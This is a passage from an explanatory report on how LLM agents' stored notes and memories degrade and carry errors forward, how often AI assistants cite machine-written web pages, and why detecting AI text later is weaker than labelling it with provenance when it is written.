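In other tests, notes improved an agent's performance at first, but the gains later shrank or disappeared. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it completed 20% of its purchases without notes. It completed 64% with notes drawn from 8 earlier shopping sessions, but only 20% with notes drawn from 128 sessions. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined through update 100.

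Newer models showed a similar pattern on a longer stream of ARC-AGI puzzles, even when a coding agent was free to inspect, revise and delete its own notes:

| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring the decline from the best score overstates it a little, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be partly luck. It is fairer to compare the final scores with those the models got without notes. By the end, two models did worse than without notes, one did equally well, and Claude Sonnet 5 still scored eight points higher. The paper's caption is wrong that all four models fell to or below their starting level.

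Longer prompts do not account for the losses, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points. The team also used software to search for a better prompt, and the resulting instruction for the model to distrust its notes recovered part of the loss.

A weaker model can make good notes worse by updating them. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write notes for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and then had the much smaller GPT-5-nano keep updating them from the same set of records. The notes became less useful to all three models that relied on them. A wiki built by a strong model and maintained by a cheaper one could have the same problem.

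### What goes wrong in an update

Some errors begin when the model groups examples that do not belong together. The ARC-AGI stream contained six types of puzzle. The model took 71 steps and 568 examples to collect all six when it could keep raw examples indefinitely. But when it had to write lessons at every step, from eight new examples at a time, it often merged different types into one lesson.

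A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In ALFWorld, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled the agent on tasks that required cleaning it first. The claim about the pump lost its condition in the same way when "below −10 °C" disappeared from the overview. Notes can also be too narrow. After repeated updates on one family of puzzles, the model still solved the puzzles it had seen but failed simple variations of them.

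One bad entry can do noticeable harm. When Zhang and colleagues deleted one stored procedure from a set of WebShop notes, the agent's success rate rose. The procedure had encouraged the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything.

To find out which part of the updating did the most damage, they changed what GPT-5.4 could see and do while it wrote notes on the puzzle stream:

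| Method of updating | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Edit existing notes (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call editing notes in place the most damaging single step. Banning it while still allowing deletion raised accuracy by 20.8 points. But hiding the earlier notes from a model that could only add new ones raised accuracy by 20 points, so reading old notes while writing new ones seems to have been about as harmful. Even with the best set of notes, accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with the raw records. That loss must have occurred when the model first summarised each batch.

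The equivalent for a wiki would be to write each new page from the raw folder without showing the model the existing pages. That would stop old errors from affecting the new page, but make it harder to link pages or combine several documents, which are the main reasons for having the wiki.

### How well raw records do

Zhang and colleagues also compared full logs of earlier tasks, placed in the prompt, with four kinds of consolidated notes made from the same experience. They ran the comparison in ALFWorld and in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. The full logs beat every kind of notes in five of seven combinations of model and environment. With GPT-5.4-mini in ALFWorld, for example, the success rate was 54% without memory, 58% to 85% with consolidated notes and 90% with the full logs. In the other two combinations, both in AppWorld, notes made by a method called ACE did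 better than the full logs.

When an agent on the puzzle stream could choose between keeping examples and writing lessons, it mostly kept examples. It was about twice as accurate as an agent that had to turn everything into lessons. Removing its ability to write lessons made no difference or helped slightly, but removing its raw examples lowered its performance to that of an agent without memory.

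The logs and examples in these experiments were useful by design. An agent's record of its own work may contain mistakes, and then keeping everything can backfire. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that stored past tasks and retrieved the most similar ones as examples. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each started with a small set of examples and followed one of four rules about what to add:

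| What the agent added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On hospital records and driving tasks, agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new. The agents tended to imitate the outputs they retrieved, and did so more closely when the new task was more similar to the stored one. An agent could therefore repeat a stored mistake in a new output, which it then stored as another example. In the driving test, Xiong and colleagues compared the agent with a version whose stored outputs they had replaced with correct ones. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the two widened as it worked through more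 tasks.

The last row of the table is close to a best case, because it depends on knowing the right answer. A company can rarely check an assistant's work that way. In the driving test, relying on a language model's approval instead did not beat the fixed set of examples.

### How a deleted error can return

Imitation can also let an error survive the deletion of the note that introduced it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Suppose the agent that buys equipment for the engineering firm has stored the rule "Never choose this pump for outdoor sites". It then picks a rival pump for every outdoor site, and those projects go well. When it later looks through its purchase records for lessons, it sees these successes and writes a new rule, "Use the rival pump outdoors".

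Someone now discovers that the first rule was too broad and deletes it, but the second rule remains. Even if that person deletes it too, the agent could draw the same lesson again from the purchase records. Those records don't show that the original pump would have worked at −5 °C, because the rule kept the agent from trying it.

Wang and colleagues express the risk in one round of rule-writing as a product of three probabilities:

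q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the agent writes its new rule from records it made with a faulty rule in its prompt. α is the chance that a rule written from those records is also faulty, and η is the chance that such a faulty rule then gets into the memory. If these were 50%, 40% and 90%, the formula would give 18%. Excluding those records lowers q, and checking new rules before storing them lowers η. The formula describes a single round and does not imply that errors must multiply over time.

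Wang and colleagues' audit is weak evidence that one faulty rule causes another in practice, though the mechanism is plausible. They marked a rule as faulty if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it did not. In most of the six settings, rules with a faulty ancestor were faulty more often than other rules, by as much as 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make harmless rules look faulty. Wang and colleagues also give no group sizes for these comparisons and did not recheck the totals against the original logs.

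Their remedy, which they call Anti-Persistence, has better support. The agent keeps records of its tasks and their outcomes but stores no rules. For each new task, it retrieves up to about five similar records and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance from them, which it discards afterwards. A selection method learns from past results which option to use. Wang and colleagues tested what happened if the agent stored the guidance instead:

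| Model and environment | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Across three models and three environments, Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of tasks on average, compared with 53.5% for an agent that reused old records and 49.0% for one that stored only rules. It scored highest in seven of the nine combinations of model and environment. Both exceptions involved Gemma 4. In ALFWorld, an agent called Reflexion, which writes comments on its own attempts, scored 98.0% to Anti-Persistence's 97.3%. In ScienceWorld, an agent that kept both records and rules scored 56.3% to Anti-Persistence's 54.1%. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so the agents appear roughly tied in these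 two cases.

Averaged over the nine combinations, the agent that wrote fresh guidance made about 9.3 model calls per task, slightly fewer than the roughly 9.5 made by the agent that reused old records.

Anti-Persistence does not fully break the loop, because temporary guidance can still lead to a bad action, and the record of that action stays in memory. In the purchasing example, the record of repeated rival pump purchases would stay in memory even if the agent had never stored a rule.

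### Whether wrong facts persist too

The notes in these experiments mostly give an agent instructions, whereas a wiki mostly records facts. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied factual errors in the memory of an assistant that chats with a user through text and images. The assistant writes a record for each turn and may merge it with older records on the same subject. The researchers planted wrong values in 133 cases and let the rest of the conversation run. In a control version, they only reordered the sentences of the same records.

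At the end of the conversation, 80% of the planted errors were still in the memory. The assistant answered 45% of the affected questions wrongly, compared with 2% in the control version. In 97% of its wrong answers, it quoted an altered record as evidence. The assistant got fewer questions wrong, 28%, when the researchers removed a fact instead of changing it.

A wrong value in the memory raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image contained the right answer, but by only 10 when one did. A second source can therefore prevent much of the harm, as long as it does not draw on the faulty record.

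Jiang and colleagues then asked the assistant to check its own answers. When they didn't say that an answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of the cases with a planted value. When they did, it usually attributed the error to its reasoning, because the record appeared to support the answer. They point out that if every record and every earlier version contains the same wrong value, a check against the memory will pass. An LLM wiki's periodic check has the same limit unless it also checks the raw folder.

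The assistant could repair some of its mistakes if it had access to older material. MemDoctor, the repair method the paper is named after, searches lower-ranked records and earlier versions for a missing fact and, if needed, rewrites a record from the original conversation. On 1,711 questions, it corrected 94 wrong answers but made 44 right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. The largest gain, 27 points, came on questions about conflicting information. These often depended on a detail the assistant had dropped when it first wrote the record, so the detail could be recovered only from the original conversation.

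New evidence does not always correct an old error. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, followed one agent that rewrote a running summary after every action. At one point, the summary said the agent was in a bathroom with a metal pot containing an unknown substance, when it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent's next observation showed both mistakes. The agent corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot through several more updates, although it repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The claim later became vague and then disappeared without a correction, while the mistake about the room came back. Choi and colleagues chose this run after looking at the results, so it illustrates how an error can persist but does not show how often that happens.

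### The case for writing notes anyway

Notes can help a lot, at least at first. Notes from eight WebShop sessions tripled the agent's success rate, and all four newer models improved before they declined. Wang and colleagues also tested an agent on 30 AppWorld tasks with and without rules that GPT-5.5 had written. The agent succeeded on 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately incorrect ones. The incorrect rules lowered the total by only one task, so in this test correct rules helped far more than incorrect ones hurt.

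Checking notes before storing them may preserve some of the benefit. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules for the WebShop agent that stored only rules, success rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Wang and colleagues report only totals for these tests, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

Raw records also accumulate without limit, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction. An agent that retrieves five records per task reads the same amount whether it has stored a hundred or a million, so the difficulty is usually finding the right five rather than storing them all. Retrieving more records doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues doubled the number to ten, success in ALFWorld with Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 96.0% to 91.3%.

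Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that the agent seldom retrieved or that had led to poor results. For the hospital agent, this cut the memory from 1,012 records to 248 and raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9%. For the network agent, 82 records worked as well as 860. In both cases, the researchers again used known answers to judge which records were useful. When a language model judged the records instead, the same method lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.8%.

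Pruning a factual store this way would be risky. A rule that deletes rarely retrieved documents might remove the pump's test report and keep the overview. An agent can lose one of many similar examples without much harm, but the firm has only one report of those trials.

### From task rules to facts

The fall from 19 solved puzzles to about 10 does not mean that half the claims in an LLM wiki will become wrong. An agent's rule only has to help it finish a task, so even a crude one can be good, but a factual claim has to be true and keep the conditions under which it holds.

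Some causes of the decline probably matter less when notes record facts rather than rules. A model that tries to draw one lesson from many cases may group unrelated examples, but summarising a single report involves no such grouping. The risk remains for topic pages that combine several documents. Rewriting can also drop a condition, which is a problem for both facts and rules.

Wrong facts may also be harder to notice than bad rules. An agent that follows a bad rule fails at its task, and the failure goes into its records. But a buyer who rejects a pump because of a wrong fact may never find out that it would have worked.

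How the model updates its pages may matter more than how often. If it rereads all the relevant raw documents for each update, it works much like GPT-5.4 in the whole-set test, where accuracy stayed at 100%. Editing a page using only the old page and the newest document is closer to the test in which accuracy fell by almost half. Karpathy's pattern allows both methods, because keeping the raw folder does not ensure that the model rereads it.

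## How much machine-written text AI answers now cite

The simulations above deliberately gave models machine-written pages. Commercial assistants choose their own sources from the live web, so researchers collect the pages used in real answers and run them through a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Their estimates of the machine-written share range from 7% to 46%, and much of the spread seems to come from differences in the kinds of questions they asked.

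### An audit of four assistants

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the web pages ordinary users see. The 432 questions on politics and health came from a public collection of questions people had asked search-enabled chatbots in spring 2025. That collection had nothing suitable on the environment, so the 280 environmental questions came from users of a chatbot that answers from scientific reports on climate and biodiversity. All the questions were in English, and the researchers dropped any that concerned only countries other than the United States.

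The assistants cited 26,266 different pages. Software could extract the text of 19,154 of them, and the detector Pangram classified 3,056 of these, or 16%, as machine-written. The true share is probably higher, because Pangram missed about 31% of the articles in a test set drawn from news sites that journalists had identified as machine-written.

The assistants differed widely:

| Assistant | Cited pages classed as machine-written | Share of citations going to its 25 most-cited sites |
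|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% | 15.6% |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 27.9% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% | 31.6% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% | 29.9% |

Copilot's figure may be high partly because it relied about half as much as the other assistants on its most-cited sites (last column). It therefore drew more of its sources from little-known sites, where machine-written pages were more common. The 25 sites that the four assistants cited most overall, including Wikipedia and several US government agencies, supplied only 2.9% of the machine-written pages.

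ChatGPT's 7.3% is too low for a direct comparison with the overall 16% because it is 765 machine-written pages out of all 10,453 that ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the software could not extract. If extraction failed as often for ChatGPT's sources as for the whole set, about 10% of ChatGPT's readable pages would be machine-written.

Machine-written pages made up 16.3% of the sources on health, 13.3% on the environment and 11.1% on politics. The environment leads only in the number of pages, although Allaham and Diakopoulos describe it as the topic with the highest proportion. These percentages are rough because a machine-written page counts twice if two assistants cited it, which raises them, and the total includes unreadable pages, which lowers them.

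A list of banned sites would not remove most of these pages. The audit found machine-written pages on 1,754 sites, and two thirds of those sites had only one. The 35 sites with the most machine-written pages accounted for about a quarter of the total. Some of them, such as biologyinsights.com, had only machine-written pages in the sample, but the 35 also include Reddit, where Pangram classed 457 of 520 cited pages as human-written.

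### Why another count found far more

Druck and Smith checked the web pages that ChatGPT had cited for their own questions, using the detector GPTZero. They did this twice, five months apart:

| Type of question | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity questions, such as "best restaurants" | 41.1% | 45.8% |
| Editorial questions, such as career advice | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 38.9% | 42.7% |

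ChatGPT's January share is about four times the roughly 10% that the audit implies. The type of question probably explains much of the gap. Entity questions made up 84% of Druck and Smith's set, and the sources for these questions were twice as likely to be machine-written as those for editorial questions, with the same assistant and detector. Marketers target "best of" questions, so they have a reason to publish many pages about them. A question about vaccines or sea levels is more likely to lead to a health agency or a scientific body.

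The choice of detector probably matters less. When Allaham and Diakopoulos ran both detectors on the same 105 articles from the suspect news sites, Pangram flagged 72 and GPTZero flagged 73. The detectors disagreed about 19 articles, but the disagreements almost cancelled out in the totals.

The two studies also treated mixed text differently. Druck and Smith counted a page as machine-written if GPTZero labelled it either "AI" or "Mixed", while Allaham and Diakopoulos left out pages that Pangram called "Possibly AI". Adding those pages back would raise their audit's overall figure only from 16% to 17.4%. In a large sample of web articles, GPTZero labelled 6.4% as mixed. If the same share of ChatGPT's sources were mixed, leaving out the mixed pages would lower Druck and Smith's January figure from 38.9% to about 32.5%, and most of the gap between the studies would remain.

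The 16% figure is the better guide to how often assistants cite machine-written pages on matters of public interest, and Druck and Smith's 45.8% is better for shopping and other comparisons. Neither study weighted its questions by how often people ask them, so neither figure applies to AI answers overall.

Machine-written sources may be becoming more common. Druck and Smith asked the same questions in January and June 2026, and the machine-written share rose by 3.8 points. An earlier study by their employer, Graphite, classed as machine-written 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. The gap between that figure and 38.9% is weaker evidence of a rise, because the earlier study counted only articles, covered two assistants and, according to a copy on KEYT, took its questions from search keywords in ten categories.

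### How much of the web is machine-written

About half of new online articles are mainly machine-written, according to the best available estimate. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* used a random sample of 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each had at least 100 words and was dated between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite ran every article through three detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) and averaged their results. The share that was mainly machine-written reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. It has stayed near 50% since early 2025, and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

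Graphite argues in its report that machine-written articles do badly in search, a conclusion that suits its business as a search-marketing firm. The three detector companies gave Graphite access to their tools, and GPTZero's *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?* describes the work as a partnership. Detector companies also benefit if people believe that half of all new articles are machine-written. Graphite has published the detectors' results but not the articles' URLs, so outsiders can check the averages but cannot run other detectors on the same articles.

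The company's findings are also hard to reconcile with each other. The report, citing the earlier study, says machine-written articles "largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT". Two of the report's four researchers, Druck and Smith, later found that about 40% of the references ChatGPT gave for their questions were machine-written.

Graphite's "half of new articles" covers any page that its software recognised as an article or a list, whoever published it, not just news. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in summer 2025. Pangram classed about 9% of them as partly or fully machine-written, and the share was higher in small local papers and on topics such as weather.

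Estimates that cover both older and newer pages are lower but vary more. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled English pages from Common Crawl. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive but included every language and corrected its estimates for detector errors.

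| Study | Pages counted | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 49.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Over a third |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language, August 2026 | About 24% |

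The second row covers only a small part of the web. According to Pew Research Center's methodology notes, 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that software can read, and those pages are not a random sample.

The gap between 10% and 32.8% is harder to explain, because both figures describe English pages in the same archive a month apart, and both studies used a free version of Pangram. The 10% from Bestvater and colleagues is the share of pages that the detector flagged, uncorrected for the ones it missed. If both figures are right, the detector missed roughly 70% of the machine-written pages in their sample. In the tests that Visokay and colleagues relied on, it missed about 28% of fully machine-written English text. It may miss more text that a model has only edited, and the studies may have used different settings or excluded different pages. For now, the machine-written share of English pages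 is uncertain by a factor of about three.

Even the highest of these figures is far below an early forecast. A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

Visokay and colleagues also found that the share of pages with machine-written text is growing faster. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. This can be true even if Graphite is right that the machine-written share of new articles has levelled off. If half of what is added to an archive is machine-written, and the archive was once almost entirely human-written, its machine-written share will keep rising for years.

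The increase is concentrated on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score that rises when other well-linked sites link to a site. Machine-written text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the most connected group. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses but only about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses. An assistant that searches only the sites of well-known institutions will therefore retrieve less machine-written text than one that searches widely. This is consistent with the difference between Copilot and its rivals.

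It is unclear whether deployed assistants favour machine-written pages, as the search systems did in Yu and colleagues' simulation. The audit's 16% is half of Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English pages, but well above Pew's. Neither estimate is quite the right comparison, because the pages that could answer a question about vaccines are not a random sample of the web. A fair test would compare the pages an assistant cites with all the pages its search returned for the same question, but outsiders normally see only the citations.

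### Machine-written pages that reached later answers

Some of these pages come from tools much like the assistants that cite them. The website factually.co calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and warns on its home page that "accuracy is hard". Allaham and Diakopoulos found 28 of its pages among the assistants' sources, and Pangram classed all 28 as machine-written. Copilot cited factually.co more often on politics than any other machine-written source. The site publishes an AI tool's output on the open web, where other companies' assistants find it.

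Grokipedia, a machine-written encyclopedia that the AI company xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, is a larger case. In *Invisible Source Skew*, Klonick and DiResta (2026) cite an outside estimate that AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, had cited its pages about 356,000 times. They also report that Grokipedia appears not to have updated any article since 24 April 2026. An analysis of more than 34,000 of its pages found that the system had neither accepted nor rejected any suggested correction for over three months, and that more than 13,000 were still pending.

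When Klonick and DiResta wrote in August, Grokipedia still said that SpaceX had not yet gone public and that the actor Vincent Pastore was alive. An assistant that relied on those pages could repeat both errors, and its users might not notice that the pages were no longer being corrected, though Klonick and DiResta do not report an answer that repeated them. The estimate of 356,000 also comes without a total number of citations, so it does not show what share of answers used Grokipedia.

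AI answers can also cite machine-written text from established publishers. Pangram classed 35 of the 78 cited pages from the *Times of India* as machine-written, and the newspaper was Gemini's most frequent source of such pages in answers to political questions. This case is less certain than factually.co because it rests entirely on the detector's classification. An editor may also have checked the articles before publication. Pangram flagged 15 of 1,180 cited Wikipedia pages, few enough that false positives alone could explain them.

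None of this shows how often the cited pages were wrong, since a machine-written page can be accurate. Russell and colleagues found some evidence that machine-written articles are more likely to contain errors. In their newspaper sample, articles that Pangram flagged as machine-written were 8.2 times as likely to contain invented claims as those it classed as human. Most flagged articles may still have contained none. If 1% of the articles classed as human contained invented claims, for example, about 8% of the flagged ones would. The ratio also may not hold for other kinds of pages, such as health sites or product reviews. Two of Russell's coauthors, Emi and Spero, also wrote the technical report on Pangram.

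The counts don't show how often an assistant cites its own earlier answers. The detectors estimate whether a model wrote a page, but the studies did not establish which model or what the page drew on. Some of the 3,056 pages in the audit may report new facts that a person gathered and a model wrote up. Others may repeat a page that the assistant cited in the same answer. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to trace each claim to its original source.

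Both counts also cover only one step, an assistant citing a machine-written page. To follow an error further, researchers would need dated copies of the original page, the answer that used it, and any later page based on that answer. Users rarely publish the answers they receive, and outsiders cannot search the company wikis where many of those answers end up.

Auditors can seldom rely on authors to disclose AI use. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the pages that Pangram had flagged and found no statement that AI had helped write them. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged newspaper articles and found that the author had not disclosed any use of AI in 96.5% of cases, and the publisher had not either in 94%.

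## Detecting machine-written text later, or labelling it when it is written

When the engineering firm's assistant writes the quarterly overview, the software that runs it has the model's name and version, the time, and a list of the documents in the prompt. Saving these details with the page would take a few hundred bytes, but they are lost when the manager pastes only the text into the wiki. A later reader has to infer from the wording who wrote the page, and can learn almost nothing from it about which documents the model read.

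This is the main argument for labelling text when a model writes it. The alternative is to leave the text unmarked and run a detector over it later. Detection needs no cooperation from writers, and it works on pages that people saved years ago. If it were accurate enough, a company might not need labels.

### A detector inside a retrieval system

In *LLM-Generated Text May Harm Your Retrieval!*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well detection protects a store that keeps filling with model output. They started with about 21 million Wikipedia passages from 2018 and 200 questions from each of four public question sets. In each of ten rounds, three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini) answered the questions from search results. Each model then wrote one new passage per question, and the team added these to the collection. The models wrote some passages from memory, some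 from search results, and the rest by rewording existing passages. The team deleted phrases such as "As an AI language model" that would have identified the text as machine-written.

For each question, the search returned 100 passages. A detector removed those it classed as machine-written, and the models answered from the best five that remained. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer word for word. The team used HC3, a detector from 2023, in its released form and in two retrained versions:

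| Detector | Human share of top 20, round 10 | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 64.4% | 60.4% |
| HC3 as released | 56.4% | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| HC3 retrained on human passages and direct model answers | 73.7% | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| HC3 retrained on simulated contamination | 96.7% | 64.2% | 63.4% |

In round 1, the collection was entirely human-written. By round 10, it also held about 21,600 machine-written passages, or 0.1% of the total. Without a detector, those passages filled 84% of the top 20 results, because they all addressed the same 800 questions. A store can therefore be almost entirely human-written while machine text dominates the results on particular topics.

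The released detector, HC3, brought back many human-written passages, but accuracy was lower with it than with no detector in all four rounds the paper reports, because it also discarded good evidence. In round 1, when every passage was human-written, it classed about 7% of them as machine-written.

To simulate contamination, the team had Llama write passages using every method in the experiment, mixed them into the collection, and then had Llama write a second batch from the mixture. The HC3 detector, when trained on that second batch, wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of human passages. It also caught text by Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, though neither model had contributed to its training data. The training passages came from the same prompts as the test passages, so an operator who doesn't know how the machine text in a store was produced may get a weaker result.

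### How many flagged documents are human

The effect of a 7% error rate depends on how much of the store is machine-written. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are machine-written and the detector catches 93% of them. It flags those 93 documents, but also 63 (7%) of the 900 human-written ones, so 40% of the 156 flagged documents are human-written. If only 10 of the 1,000 documents were machine-written, 88% of the flagged documents would be human-written.

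In general, the human share of the flagged documents is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

where p is the share of the store that is machine-written, f is the false-positive rate and d is the share of machine-written documents that the detector catches.

Current detectors do far better than HC3. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary language models with commercial detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Gemini 4 Carbon, given a simple prompt, and the detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Among 9,687 human-written English documents, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. At those rates, a scan of the 1,000 documents would produce 97 correct flags and probably no false ones, so the base-rate problem has largely disappeared for unedited English text.

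One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker, and the researchers left non-English text and documents of doubtful authorship out of the false-positive count. Allaham and Diakopoulos also found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero, but they tested only 200 human texts, too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Pangram's misses on suspect news sites in the same audit suggest that it may also catch less in ordinary use than on benchmarks.

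The false-positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero and Pangram seldom labelled these essays "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

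Detectors may wrongly flag some writers more often than others. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a test of seven older detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors misclassified 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. Newer detectors may have fixed this. A company can easily check its chosen detector by running it on documents its staff wrote before 2022.

Every detection scan also costs money. In Desai and colleagues' test, checking 1,000 documents of about 750 words cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. Scanning a wiki of 100,000 such pages would cost between $2,700 and $37,600, and the company would have to pay again to scan pages that change.

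### Why rewriting and editing hide the writer

The base-rate example assumes that a person or a model wrote each document alone, but retrieval loops can mix human and machine text. In Huang, Zhu and colleagues' simulation, early machine passages were clearly more predictable than human ones, a difference that detectors can use. Later passages drew on both human and machine text, and their predictability moved towards that of human writing. The version of the HC3 detector trained only on direct answers caught 98.9% of the passages that models wrote from search results in the first round, but 86% of those from the tenth.

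More training on recycled text did not fully solve this problem. When the team trained HC3 on a third batch instead of the second, the detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of human passages because the machine text by then closely resembled human writing.

Editing blurs the difference from the other side. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 published abstracts, then ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on the originals and the new versions:

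| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Improved versions of the 2013–2015 abstracts | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Improved versions of the 2023–2025 abstracts | 80.1% | 48.5% |

Nobody knows whether the flags in the second row are mistakes, because the researchers who wrote those abstracts may have used AI and did not have to record it. Labels added when the abstracts were written would have shown which flags were wrong. Without them, even a study designed to measure the detectors' errors could not count those errors.

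Karr and colleagues also put the model's rewrites through Undetectable AI, a tool for evading detectors, and the two detectors then flagged at most about 4% of them. A manager who saves an overview has no reason to use such a tool, so evasion is a smaller worry in a company wiki than on the web, where a content farm may want its pages to pass as human-written.

A person who edits a model's draft can lower a detector's score without trying to deceive anyone. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that scores each word for signs of AI editing. Its overall score rose when a model edited a text further, fell when people edited a machine-written text, and hardly changed when people edited one another's work. If the manager had tidied the overview's style but left "fails in the cold" unchanged, the page would have looked more human without being more accurate.

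Evidence of AI editing is imperfect even at the level of single words. Given one AI-edited word and one untouched word, MixDetect scores the edited one higher 88.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other traces depend on habits of phrasing, which a writer can remove by deleting the telltale words. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text.

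### What a perfect detector could not tell

A perfect detector would flag both the overview and the assistant's answer in the purchasing memo as machine-written, but the buyer would still not know that they rest on the same 40 trials. *Who Wrote This?* separates judging that a text looks machine-written from attributing it to the process that produced it. A knowledge store needs this attribution, but the finished text often does not contain enough information to make it.

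Detectors can now partly identify which model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the writer. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. But Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five models tested, named the right company for only 35% of texts from the other eight developers. It identified the exact model for just one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. If a company learns that one version of its assistant drops temperature limits from summaries, it cannot use a detector to find the pages that version wrote.

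The sources are even harder to recover. "The pump is unreliable" could come from the test report, the customer's complaint or no document at all. Metales and colleagues' best method for recognising when two articles share a source missed most of the real cases, even though it was given both articles.

Counting a text's machine rewrites from its words alone also looks hopeless, at least with the signals that detectors use today. In Huang, Zhu and colleagues' simulation, the tenth-round passages had gone through the most machine rewriting, yet they looked more human than the early ones.

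### What a useful label contains

The single word "AI-generated" would add little to what a good detector provides. A useful label has to hold the facts that nobody can recover later, and five fields cover most of them. The values here are invented, like the rest of the pump example:

| Field | Quarterly overview | Assistant's answer in the purchasing memo |
|---|---|---|
| Writer and version | Office Assistant 4.2 | Office Assistant 4.3 |
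| Date | 14 April 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Inputs | Pump test report, version 2; the quarter's other test reports | Quarterly overview, version 1 |
| Rewrites since the root source | 1 | 2 |
| Checked by | Nobody | Nobody |

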